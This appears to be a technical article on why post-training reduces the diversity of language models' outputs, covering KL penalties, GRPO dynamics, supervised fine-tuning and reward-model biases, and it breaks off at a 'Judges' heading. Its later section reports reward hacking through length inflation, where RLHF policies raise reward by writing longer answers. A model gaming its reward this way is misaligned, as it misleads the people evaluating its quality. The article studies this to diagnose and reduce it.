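Suppose answer $a$ recommends watering the houseplant less often and answer $b$ recommends a pot with better drainage. Both are good advice, but the starting model gives $a$ twice as often as $b$. The table shows the odds of $a$ to $b$ under the best policy.

| Rewards | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
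| Equal | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| $a$ earns 0.1 more | 5.4 to 1 | 297 to 1 |
| $b$ earns 0.1 more | 1 to 1.4 | 1 to 74 |

A rubric can easily produce a reward gap of 0.1. In the houseplant rubric, using plain language has a weight of 1 out of 8, so it adds 0.125 to the reward. Meeting that criterion multiplies an answer's odds by 3.5 at $\beta=0.1$ and by 518 at $\beta=0.02$. A learned reward model also rarely gives two answers exactly the same score, so a small quirk in the scoring can decide between answers that a person would consider equally good.

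GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) build on this formula in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They call a policy multimodal if all high-reward answers have a high probability, and show that under common settings, the best policy is not multimodal. This can happen when the penalty is weak and the rewards differ. At $\beta=0.001$, which they describe as a common value, if two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as likely as the other.

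The best policy can also fail the test when rewards are equal, if the starting probabilities are very different. If the starting model writes one correct proof a hundred times as often as another, the best policy keeps that ratio however strong the penalty is. The phrase "designed to mode collapse" fits this case less well, because the objective only preserves an existing imbalance among correct answers.

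$\beta$ determines how much extra reward an answer needs to overcome a low starting probability. GX-Chen and colleagues illustrated this with a toy policy that chose among 100 tokens. Tokens in one group each had a reward of 0.75 and a starting probability of about 0.017, while those in another each had a reward of 1 and a starting probability of about 0.0026. The formula predicts that the two groups become equally likely at $\beta=0.132$. In the experiment, the lower-reward tokens were still more likely at $\beta=0.15$, but the higher-reward tokens were more likely at $\beta=0.10$.

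The proofs assume that training reaches the exact optimum, which real runs may never do. When the same researchers trained a small chat model with GRPO and a learned reward model, the average number of distinct kinds of answer fell only from 4.01 to 3.96.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse because $e^{r/\beta}$ is never zero, so every answer the starting model could give keeps some probability. The two papers agree on the mathematics but differ on what counts as collapse. At odds of 297 to 1, answer $b$ is still possible, but 97 per cent of users who requested ten answers would never see it.

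The same paper also shows that the penalty does contain a term for variety:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=H(\pi)+\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\pi_0(y).$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the policy over whole outputs. The second is larger for policies that concentrate on outputs the starting model was likely to give. Raising $\beta$ strengthens both terms, so the penalty cannot promote variety without also pulling the policy towards those outputs.

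Some developers use the *forward* KL divergence instead, which averages over the starting model's outputs rather than the policy's. A common belief is that this preserves more modes. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters less than the strength of the penalty, the rewards and the starting probabilities. With equal rewards, the forward version leaves the odds unchanged too. With unequal rewards, its optimum is

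$$\pi(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_0(y)}{\Lambda-r(y)},$$

where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If $a$ and $b$ are the only possible answers and $a$ earns 0.1 more, this gives 4.4 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$ and 16 to 1 at $\beta=0.02$. The second figure is far below the 297 to 1 of the usual penalty, so the direction can matter a great deal when the penalty is weak.

GRPO complicates the calculation by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within the group. Suppose half of the rollouts give answer $a$, the other half give $b$, and their rewards differ by 0.1. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1 and −1, and the gap grows from 0.1 to 2. GRPO doesn't divide the KL penalty by the standard deviation, so at this point in training a penalty with $\beta=0.1$ restrains the policy only as much as one with $\beta=0.005$ would without the division. The standard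 deviation changes as the policy does, so the formula for $\pi^*$ is no longer exact.

The optimal policy does not explain everything that happens in training. GX-Chen and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if the format was correct, and anything else earned 0. With an ordinary KL penalty, the optimal policy would have kept the starting model's odds between the two numbers. But across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the runs with this penalty produced only one number by the end. Most settled on 1, which the starting model already produced more often. An optimum that preserves the starting odds cannot explain why a run settles on 2, so some of the collapse must come from how training proceeds.

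### Why common answers pull ahead

A language model computes its probabilities from unrestricted scores called *logits*. With one logit $z_i$ for each option, the *softmax* function gives

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

To simplify, suppose a policy has one logit for each complete answer. A small increase in $z_i$ raises $p_i$ in proportion to $p_i(1-p_i)$ and lowers every other $p_k$ in proportion to $p_ip_k$. Adding up the effects on the expected reward gives

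$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The factor $p_i$ reflects how often the policy samples the answer and can learn from it. Consider three answers, of which two are correct. The average reward is 0.9, and the expected updates are proportional to the values in the last column.

| Answer | Probability | Reward | Reward minus average | Update to logit |
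|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and correct | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Less common and correct | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.09 |

Both correct answers gain probability from the wrong one, but the logit of the more common correct answer rises twice as fast. The odds between the two correct answers therefore grow beyond 2 to 1, even though their rewards are equal.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, prove the general version of this result. If $a_i$ is the difference between answer $i$'s reward and the average, then

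$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,a_i-p_j\,a_j.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.03 for the two correct answers. An answer that is ahead gets a larger update, which increases its lead. The proof assumes a separate logit for each outcome, very small steps and exact averages instead of samples. A real language model builds its answers token by token, using the same weights for all of them, so the equation describes it only by analogy.

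The paper concludes from this theorem that collapse is inevitable whenever the objective is expected reward, regardless of exploration, entropy bonuses or the choice of optimiser, but the theorem doesn't prove that much. If a policy gives only correct answers with equal rewards, every reward equals the average, so the updates are zero and a 2-to-1 split stays the same. In the three-answer example, the wrong answer never quite disappears, so the common answer's lead keeps growing, but more and more slowly. Solving the equations gives odds of about 4 to 1 when the wrong answer has fallen to 1 per cent and about 10 to 1 at 0.1 per cent. Falling from 1 to 0.1 per cent takes about nine times as long as the initial fall to 1 per cent.

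The effect also depends on the optimiser. The factor $p_i$ appears when training follows the ordinary gradient of the logits. The *natural gradient* removes that factor in this simplified setting and leaves the odds between tied answers unchanged. The paper's abstract describes the log-odds as changing in line with the difference in reward, which would also mean no drift between ties. A KL penalty changes the objective, and the new objective's unique optimum keeps tied answers at their starting odds. However, Sinha and colleagues are right that the penalty opposes the feedback without removing it.

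The researchers also tested the idea on a grid where an agent could reach two end points with the same reward. Thirty-five paths led to the first end point and only seven to the second. The agent found both early in GRPO training, but by the end it went to the first almost every time, even with an entropy bonus. When the researchers divided each reward by how often its end point occurred in the group, the agent kept visiting both. This is good evidence that frequency caused the collapse on the grid. A language model might behave similarly when it can phrase one piece of advice in many more ways than another.

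The forum post *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* offers a related hypothesis and proposes a different update rule. Under this rule, each action receives only a finite total amount of reinforcement, so the policy need not end up always choosing the same action.

For wrong answers, the factor $p_i$ has the opposite effect. Common mistakes lose more probability than rare ones, so the probability left on mistakes is spread more evenly among them, as Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*. Training can therefore make a policy's correct answers less varied while making its errors more varied.

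### Why rare answers get lost

The expected update is an average over many groups of rollouts, but a single group may contain no example of a rare answer. An answer with a probability of 0.05 is absent from a group of four with probability $0.95^4$, or 81 per cent, and from a group of 16 with probability 44 per cent.

A correct answer that is missing from the sampled group gets no credit in that step. If the group contains both right and wrong answers, the update makes the right ones more likely relative to the missing answer. As the missing answer becomes rarer, it appears in fewer groups. An answer with a probability of 0.01 is absent from 96 per cent of groups of four.

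The formula $p_i(r_i-\bar r)$ averages over the many times the policy misses a rare answer and the few times it samples the answer and reinforces it directly, so the misses do not by themselves bias the average update. Sampling does make runs differ, though. If two answers earn equal reward, one can take an early lead by chance, and the feedback between frequency and reinforcement then widens that lead. This may be why some runs in the experiment with random integers settled on 2.

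Gai and colleagues prove a version of this effect that they call *selection bias*. In their model of training, correct outputs have a reward of 1 and incorrect ones have a reward of 0. The training procedure draws one batch of samples from the starting model. It assigns an estimated reward of 1 to each correct output in the batch and 0 to everything else, including correct outputs that the batch missed. It then computes the best policy for those estimated rewards under a KL penalty. They show that if one correct output starts out more likely than another, the first is at least as likely to gain probability.

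For example, if the batch has four samples, a correct answer with a starting probability of 0.6 has a 97 per cent chance of appearing in it. The chance is 76 per cent for a starting probability of 0.3 and 19 per cent for 0.05. At $\beta=0.1$, the probability of each correct answer in the batch then rises by a factor of $e^{10}$, about 22,000, relative to any correct answer that the batch missed. Under these assumptions, one unlucky batch can nearly eliminate a good answer. In real training, the policy draws new samples at every step and changes only a little each time, so a single miss does much less harm.

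For their second result, *reinforcement bias*, they assume that training has identified every correct output. Each correct output then gains probability in proportion to its starting probability. Suppose two correct answers start at 0.6 and 0.3, and training eliminates a wrong answer that had the remaining 0.1. The correct answers rise to 0.667 and 0.333. The first gains twice as much, but both grow by 11 per cent, so the odds between them stay at 2 to 1.

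Gai and colleagues describe this as amplifying the model's existing preferences. The result is the same as for equal rewards under a KL penalty, and it does not reduce variety among the correct answers. Of the two biases they describe, only selection bias reduces that variety. Their remedy raises the reward for correct outputs to which the model assigns low probability.

### Why entropy falls

Token entropy often falls during training as the reward rises. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven open models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, and no KL penalty. Entropy fell steeply at the start and then continued towards zero, while performance on held-out problems rose. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73 per cent and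 the models had made 76 per cent of their eventual gains.

The policy's logits explain the direction of the change. If a small update changes each logit by $\Delta z_i$, then the entropy changes by approximately

$$\Delta H\approx-\operatorname{Cov}_{p}\left(\ln p,\;\Delta z\right).$$

In one small training step, the policy's entropy falls by approximately the covariance between each option's log-probability and the change in its logit, weighted by the policy's own probabilities. Entropy therefore falls if the likelier options tend to receive larger logit increases. In the analysis by Cui and colleagues, this happens when tokens' probabilities and advantages are strongly positively correlated. Like the theorem by Sinha and colleagues, this result assumes an idealised softmax policy.

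In the three-answer example, entropy starts at 0.90, and the updates of 0.06, 0.03 and −0.09 lower it at a rate of 0.024 per unit of step size. If only the answer with a probability of 0.1 were correct, the three updates would change sign and entropy would at first rise at the same rate. A model that already does a task fairly well tends to assign its highest probabilities to good choices, so entropy more often falls. On a task where the model assigns high probability to wrong answers, successful training may have to raise entropy before lowering it.

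Part of the decline in entropy comes from removing mistakes. If the example policy stopped giving the wrong answer and kept the correct ones at 2 to 1, its entropy would drop from 0.90 to 0.64. An entropy near zero means that the policy has also lost its alternatives among the correct answers. For a partial decline, the average entropy per token can't show how much comes from fewer mistakes and how much from less variety among correct answers, since it doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

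Cui and colleagues also found that a simple curve connects performance $R$ to entropy $H$:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b.$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the training run. Since $e^H$ is the effective number of choices for the next token, performance rises linearly as that number falls, and would reach a ceiling of $b-a$ when only one choice is left.

The curve is a pattern in the data, not a proven law. Entropy falls and performance rises over the same training steps, so the curve could fit well even if neither caused the other. None of the runs used a KL penalty, which would tend to preserve some of the policy's entropy.

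### A preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the preference data is an additional cause. Drawing on cognitive psychology, they argue that people who compare responses tend to prefer familiar text, and they report finding this *typicality bias* in preference datasets. A reward model trained on such comparisons will learn the preference.

Skobelev and colleagues summarise evidence that, when two responses were equally correct, annotators tended to favour the one to which an untuned language model assigned a higher probability. Collecting more comparisons would not remove this bias, because even a reward model that predicted the annotators' choices perfectly would reproduce it.

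The formula for the best policy shows what such a bias could do. Suppose the preference for familiar text adds $\alpha\ln\pi_0(y)$ to the reward, so an answer earns more if the starting model considers it likely. The optimum then becomes

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The bias raises the starting odds to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. If two equally good answers start at 2 to 1 and $\alpha=0.1$, the odds become 4 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$ and 64 to 1 at $\beta=0.02$. Answers that start at 100 to 1 would reach 10,000 to 1 even at $\beta=0.1$. With an unbiased reward, both pairs would keep their starting odds.

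That calculation holds if the bias has this form, but the psychological explanation is less certain. Responses to which a language model assigns high probability may also be clearer or better organised, even among equally correct responses, so some of the apparent preference for familiarity could be a preference for good writing.

*Verbalized Sampling* also claims that typicality bias is central to mode collapse. The bias cannot be necessary, because models trained with automatic checks lose variety too. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, learned to produce only the number 1 with no annotator involved. A language model used as a judge might share the bias, but human comparisons are not direct evidence that it does.

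A bias of this kind could also reduce diversity across prompts, which the proofs don't cover because they treat each prompt separately. A reward that favours the same familiar phrasing for every prompt would make an answer about a houseplant more like an answer about a tax return. Because one set of weights produces all of a model's outputs, a habit that training reinforces on some prompts may also spread to others.

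## How much diversity is lost, and at which stage of training?

A fine-tuned language model usually gives less varied answers than the model it started from, and on some measures the loss exceeds 60 per cent. Reinforcement learning causes only part of this loss. When researchers followed one family of open models through every stage of training, supervised fine-tuning removed most of the variety, and reinforcement learning then removed a little more or restored some. In an earlier experiment with summaries, however, reinforcement learning caused a large loss on its own. Some fine-tuned models also vary more than people do on the same task.

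### Diversity before and after RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, measured how reinforcement learning changed a model that summarised Reddit posts. They first trained the open model LLaMA 7B to imitate example summaries, then trained it further with PPO, using a KL penalty of $\beta=0.05$ and a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the model before PPO and 16 from the model after it, all at temperature 1.

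The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the supervised model's, both in wording (measured by EAD) and in embedding distance. A third measure, based on how often summaries contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. Because the RLHF model was trained from the supervised model, the loss of diversity must come from the reinforcement learning stage.

To measure diversity across prompts, Kirk and colleagues compared one summary of each post. The RLHF model again scored lower on wording and embedding distance, but the gap was much smaller. They also tried *best-of-16* sampling, which generates 16 summaries with the supervised model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. These summaries were at least as varied across posts as the supervised model's ordinary output. The reward model's scoring therefore can't fully explain why the RLHF model's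 summaries of different posts grew more alike, and something about training on that reward must have contributed. Both patterns also appeared in several sizes of OPT, another family of open models.

On a second task, instruction following, Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful difference in diversity between supervised and RLHF models. They suspected that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, worked less well on the longer answers this task calls for. RLHF models tend to write the longest answers. The experiments were preliminary and don't show whether diversity stayed the same or the measures missed a change.

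A stronger KL penalty made the summaries worse, as one would expect, but it also made them less diverse. This is surprising, because the best policy under the penalty approaches the supervised model as $\beta$ rises, and the supervised model's summaries were more diverse than those of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The trained policies must have been some distance from that optimum.

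RLHF did improve quality. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred the RLHF model's summaries to the supervised model's, including summaries of news articles, which neither model was trained on.

### Why supervised fine-tuning matters so much

Kirk and colleagues compared the RLHF model with the supervised model, so their main result leaves out any diversity lost before reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* covers the whole sequence of post-training stages. It uses Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a version after every training stage. The versions it studies all have 7 billion parameters and descend from one base model (a model with no fine-tuning).

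The "Think" models learn to write out their reasoning before they answer, while the "Instruct" models answer directly. Both are trained with supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other, without a separate reward model or sampling new responses during training. A third line, RL-Zero, is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

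The researchers sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including mathematics, programming, summarisation and story writing. The table shows the average change in embedding diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
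| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93% |

The figure of −38 for Instruct is relative to the base model, but Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think model, which had already lost 62 per cent of the base model's diversity. Supervised fine-tuning on new examples then raised diversity from 38 to 62 per cent of the base model's level.

The training data probably explains the difference. The Think model imitated about 2.3 million worked solutions generated by only two other models, while the Instruct data came from a broader mix of sources. But the Instruct stage also differed in its tasks and starting point, so the comparison doesn't prove that the number of sources caused the difference.

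In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) report a similar dependence on data in their supervised training runs. The more closely a model fitted the fine-tuning examples, the less varied its stories were, and adding more examples reduced variety further. They argue that the examples cover a narrower range of content than pretraining text, and that the model learns this narrowness as it learns to answer.

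If so, fine-tuning on varied data should produce varied output, and Skobelev and colleagues show that it can. They compared four small instruction-tuned models' answers to survey questions with those of human respondents. Before further training, three of the four models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers had less than two-thirds as many effective choices as people's answers did. After enough supervised fine-tuning on human answers, all four had ratios close to 1.

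Skobelev and colleagues repeated the test with programming problems, comparing the structure of the models' programs with that of human-written programs. Before fine-tuning, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64. At the lowest ratio, the model offered about 1.35 times as many effective choices as the human programmers. Fine-tuning on human programs moved the ratios towards 1, making models that had been more varied than the human programmers less varied and the others more varied.

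This is good evidence against the idea that every fine-tuned model is too uniform. It doesn't show that those models kept the diversity of their base models, because the comparison was with people. A model could lose half its original variety and still vary more than human programmers. Some of the models' extra variety may also come from faulty programs, since the human solutions had all been accepted as correct.

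### What reinforcement learning added in Olmo 3

The changes of +4 and −5 points look small partly because little diversity was left by then. The Instruct model had about 39 per cent of the base model's diversity when reinforcement learning began, so a loss of 5 points was about an eighth of what remained. These changes are also averages, and the results differ widely between tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Instruct model lost diversity equal to 37 per cent of the base model's during reinforcement learning.

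The Think model gained diversity during the same kind of training, mainly on programming and summarisation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* suggests that the Think model's diversity was already at its minimum and could only rise, whereas the Instruct model still had diversity to lose. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only one released model per stage in each line, and another training run might differ by a few points by chance.

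The RL-Zero models kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity, but this may not show that reinforcement learning causes little of the loss, because their performance also changed much less than the finished Think model's. Training that barely changes a model's performance on a task is unlikely to change its diversity on that task much either. On GSM8K, the base model answered 56 per cent of problems correctly, the RL-Zero models between 50 and 61 per cent, and the Think model 93 per cent. On story writing, a judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half of the time.

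RL-Zero models kept 99 per cent of the base model's diversity when rewarded for following instructions, but 88 per cent when rewarded for writing code that passed tests. The researchers suggest that pass-or-fail tests narrow the range of solutions more than other rewards do.

### Fewer mistakes or fewer good answers?

Removing wrong answers also reduces diversity, but that loss is harmless. To separate it from the loss of good answers, the researchers measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, first among all outputs and then among correct outputs only. If diversity still falls among correct outputs, the model has lost good alternatives.

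The share of the loss of diversity that remained among correct answers varied by task: about 83 per cent for following precise instructions, between 57 and 64 per cent for mathematics, 38 per cent for one set of programming problems and under 10 per cent for another. These figures compare the base model with the fine-tuned model, so they don't show which stage of training removed the good alternatives.

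Story writing has no wrong answers to remove in this sense. The final Think and Instruct models both lost about 63 per cent of their embedding diversity on this task, yet a judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 per cent of the time. The stories' wording became more varied as their content narrowed. For the Think line, the EAD score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while embedding diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20, so a developer who looked only at vocabulary would have concluded that training made the stories more diverse.

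The Think models lost the most diversity on questions where people disagree or hold misconceptions, with losses of 78 and 79 per cent on two such tests. On the test about contested topics, the model's answers to the same question still often contradicted each other, but the researchers couldn't tell whether this reflected a range of views or inconsistency.

Switching off the Think models' written reasoning did not restore diversity, although it cut accuracy on GSM8K by 18 per cent. This suggests that the loss of diversity comes from what the model has learned and does not depend on reasoning before answering. The measures cover only final answers, so the reasoning itself may vary more than the scores indicate.

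### Can the model still give another answer when asked?

Repeated sampling shows what a model does by default. A model that recommends the same dish to everyone might still suggest a vegan one to a user who asks. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tests whether fine-tuning weakens *in-context steerability*, the ability to adopt a requested perspective.

Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each of six values, the researchers trained one copy of a model towards one side and a second copy towards the other. They applied supervised fine-tuning to GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO to GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF to Llama-3.1. The test questions included two subject areas, work and family, that they had excluded from training.

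With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all test questions when the prompt didn't specify a side, as expected, since training rewarded that choice. But they also got steadily worse at taking the other side when told to, and this happened with DPO and RLHF as well. For those two methods, weaker regularisation towards the starting model made the decline worse after the same number of training steps. When the models answered in their own words instead of choosing an option, the decline appeared later.

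In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. It refused to follow the instruction in only a small share of them. Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the models only to recognise which answer expressed which view. This restored much of their steerability and left their default answers mostly unchanged, so the earlier training can't have erased the other perspective completely.

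The RLHF runs also help to separate the narrowing caused by chance in sampling from the narrowing caused by optimizing the reward. With only two possible answers, the researchers could calculate the expected reward exactly from the model's probabilities, without sampling. The less common answer could therefore not go missing from a batch by chance, yet the models still lost steerability. The reward was deliberately one-sided, though, so the experiment shows how far narrowing can spread under such a reward, and ordinary training may cause less.

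### Finished models compared

Most people use only finished models, and many studies compare these with base models or with each other. Springer and colleagues compared official base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote stories that began "Once upon a time". Another model labelled eight features of each story, such as its location, its genre and the main character's name, and the researchers averaged the entropy of the labels.

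The variety of stories increased with model size among base models but decreased among instruction-tuned models, widening the gap between them. Zhang, Diddee and colleagues had seen the same trend in NoveltyBench. Asking an instruction-tuned model for several different stories at once raised the entropy but didn't close the gap. Springer and colleagues suggest that larger models lose more variety because they fit the fine-tuning data more closely. Their own supervised runs support this, but the comparison of official models can't show which stage of training caused the loss.

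Different finished models also give similar responses. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, and report detailed results for 25 models. The average cosine similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same nine-word motto for a social media page about success and wealth. For comparison, a single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of the combinations of model and request.

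Asking several models adds less variety if they favour the same answers, but some of the evidence for this overlap is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar responses to each request and found that they came from about eight of the 25 models on average. All 50 might come from one model if every model had a distinct style, whereas a random set of 50 would include responses from about 22 models if the models were interchangeable. An average of eight therefore indicates that the models overlap somewhat but are still quite distinguishable.

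The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the responses appeared to form two groups, one around time as a river and the other around time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues labelled the metaphors directly. In responses from 43 open models, which Jiang and colleagues gave them, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample from 15 newer models, the figures were 80.5 and 13.6 per cent. The models therefore converge on one dominant idea rather than two, though they also produce many rare ones.

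Schaeffer and colleagues also found that some convergence remains after accounting for the similarity between any two answers to the same prompt. In the data from Jiang and colleagues, pairs of responses to the same prompt had a cosine similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. Neither study compares the models with people answering the same requests. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data and alignment among the possible causes but do not determine which is responsible.

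### Do base models solve more problems in the end?

In reasoning tasks, a model that loses variety could stop solving problems it used to solve occasionally. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that base models overtake models trained by reinforcement learning when both get many attempts at each problem. Gai and colleagues cite several other studies in which trained models gained less from extra attempts and sometimes did worse than their base models.

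An example shows how the lines can cross. Suppose a base model has a 20 per cent chance of solving each of 90 problems in a set of 100, and no chance of solving the other ten. After training, it has a 90 per cent chance of solving each of 70 problems in the set, and no chance of solving the other 30.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 63% |
| 4 | 53% | 70% |
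| 7 | 71% | 70% |
| 16 | 87% | 70% |

The trained model does far better with a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the seventh. One interpretation of such a crossover is that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at what it could already do, but adds no new abilities and removes some rare solutions. This seems plausible in the example because the trained model solves no problem that the base model could not.

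A correct final answer may be a lucky guess, which is the main difficulty with this reading. If flawed reasoning reaches the right number 1 per cent of the time, a model given 256 attempts has a 92 per cent chance of reaching it at least once. The base model's extra successes are then weak evidence of its ability to reason. Checking the reasoning as well as the answer would reduce this problem. The problem is also less serious for programs that must pass thorough tests.

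A high pass@k is also of limited use without a way to tell which attempt is right. Without such a check, one can take the most common answer. With 16 attempts at each GSM8K problem, this raised the base Olmo 3 model's accuracy by 24 per cent but the Think model's by only 0.4 per cent, because the Think model's answers were nearly all the same. The base model still stayed well below the 93 per cent that the Think model reached in one attempt.

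More recent results cast some doubt on the claim but don't settle it. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the base model, the RL-Zero models and the finished models all solved between 94 and 97 per cent of GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts. The base model caught up with the others but did not clearly overtake them. However, GSM8K is too easy to test this well, and the base model might overtake the others only after many more than 16 attempts.

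In the same paper, the scores of two finished models cross as the number of attempts rises. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the Think model led with one attempt, by 87.7 per cent to the Instruct model's 81.2. With 16 attempts, the Instruct model led by 98.2 to 95.7. Both had been through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, so a crossing is not by itself a sign that reinforcement learning is the cause.

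Gai and colleagues show that at least part of the loss is avoidable. Their extra reward for unlikely correct answers raised both pass@1 and pass@k above those of ordinary GRPO on models from several families. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't have to mean solving fewer problems over many attempts. But the original dispute is about whether the trained model outperforms the base model at every number of attempts, and an improvement over ordinary GRPO doesn't establish that.

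### Which results isolate reinforcement learning?

Only some of the studies compare the same model immediately before and after reinforcement learning, which is necessary to isolate the effect of that stage.

| Study | What it compares | Does it isolate reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | A supervised model before and after RLHF | Yes, for summaries |
| *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* | Olmo 3 models after each stage | Yes, with one model per stage |
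| Dierking and colleagues | Models during separate supervised, DPO and RLHF runs | Yes, in the RLHF runs, with a one-sided reward |
| Springer and colleagues | Official base and finished models, plus their own supervised runs | No |
| Jiang and colleagues | Finished models with each other | No |
| Skobelev and colleagues | Instruction-tuned models with people, before and after more supervised training | No |

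When a base model overtakes a trained one, we can attribute the result to reinforcement learning alone only if the two models differ in no other way. This is true of RL-Zero but not of the finished Think and Instruct models.

Even the experiments that isolate reinforcement learning differ on how much diversity it removes. One found a large loss, and the other found changes of a few points in either direction. Kirk and colleagues used a reward learned from human preferences, a KL penalty and a sampling temperature of 1. The developers of Olmo 3 used automatic checks and no KL penalty, and the researchers sampled the models at a temperature of 0.6. Any of these differences could help explain the different results.

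## How does a reward come to favour longer answers?

People who compare two answers tend to prefer the longer one, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn the same preference. Rubrics can favour length even if the judge has no such preference, because they mostly list things an answer should contain. Adding text therefore often raises the reward and rarely lowers it. In three recent experiments with rubric rewards, answers grew to roughly three or four times their original length, but in a fourth they became shorter.

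### Human preferences and reward models

*ODIN*, a 2024 paper on RLHF, describes length inflation as the most common form of reward hacking in practice and traces it largely to human raters' preference for longer responses.

Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect on the policy. Reward models usually learn from comparisons through the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

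$$P(a \succ b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(b))}}.$$

Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the longer one 60 per cent of the time. A reward model that predicts this rate correctly must score the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If developers use that score as the reward, with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of the longer answer by about 58.

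Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, studied RLHF in three settings and found that most of the increase in reward came from longer outputs. In one analysis, they stratified outputs by length, comparing rewards before and after training among outputs of similar length. Suppose that short answers have an average reward of 1 and long answers an average of 2, both before and after training. If the share of long answers rises from 20 to 80 per cent, the overall average rises from 1.2 to 1.8, even though neither short nor long answers score better than before.

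In another experiment, training on a reward that depended only on length, instead of on the reward model's scores, reproduced most of the improvement that RLHF had made over supervised fine-tuning. This result doesn't show that the longer answers were better, because an evaluator that also favours length would overrate them.

Those results describe the reward models of 2023, and newer ones behave differently. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models and one that the OpenAssistant project released in 2023. They had a language model solve school mathematics problems and kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same language model then rewrote the correct solutions more verbosely, to an average of 477 words. A reward model without length bias should rank the correct solution above the incorrect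 one equally often whether or not the correct one has been lengthened.

The older model did no better than chance when the solutions were of ordinary length, but it usually preferred the correct solution when that solution was verbose, apparently because it was responding to length and not to the mathematics. Several of the newer models had the opposite bias, and were more likely to prefer an incorrect solution when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this correction went too far.

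The test covers only mathematics, and padding a solution on request may also make it clumsier, so some of the newer models' penalty could be for poor writing rather than length. Still, the results show that we can't assume a current reward model favours longer answers. The bias is also fairly simple to reduce. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each reward model's internal representations that separated verbose from concise solutions, and removing that direction reduced the bias whether the model favoured longer or shorter solutions.

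Simpler corrections estimate how reward varies with length and subtract the trend. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), a study by the data company DatologyAI, cites a correction that raised the average accuracy of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, a standard test. Fein and colleagues warn that such corrections usually rely on data pooled across prompts and may not work when comparing answers to a single prompt. This matters for GRPO because it compares only answers to the same prompt.

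### Judges

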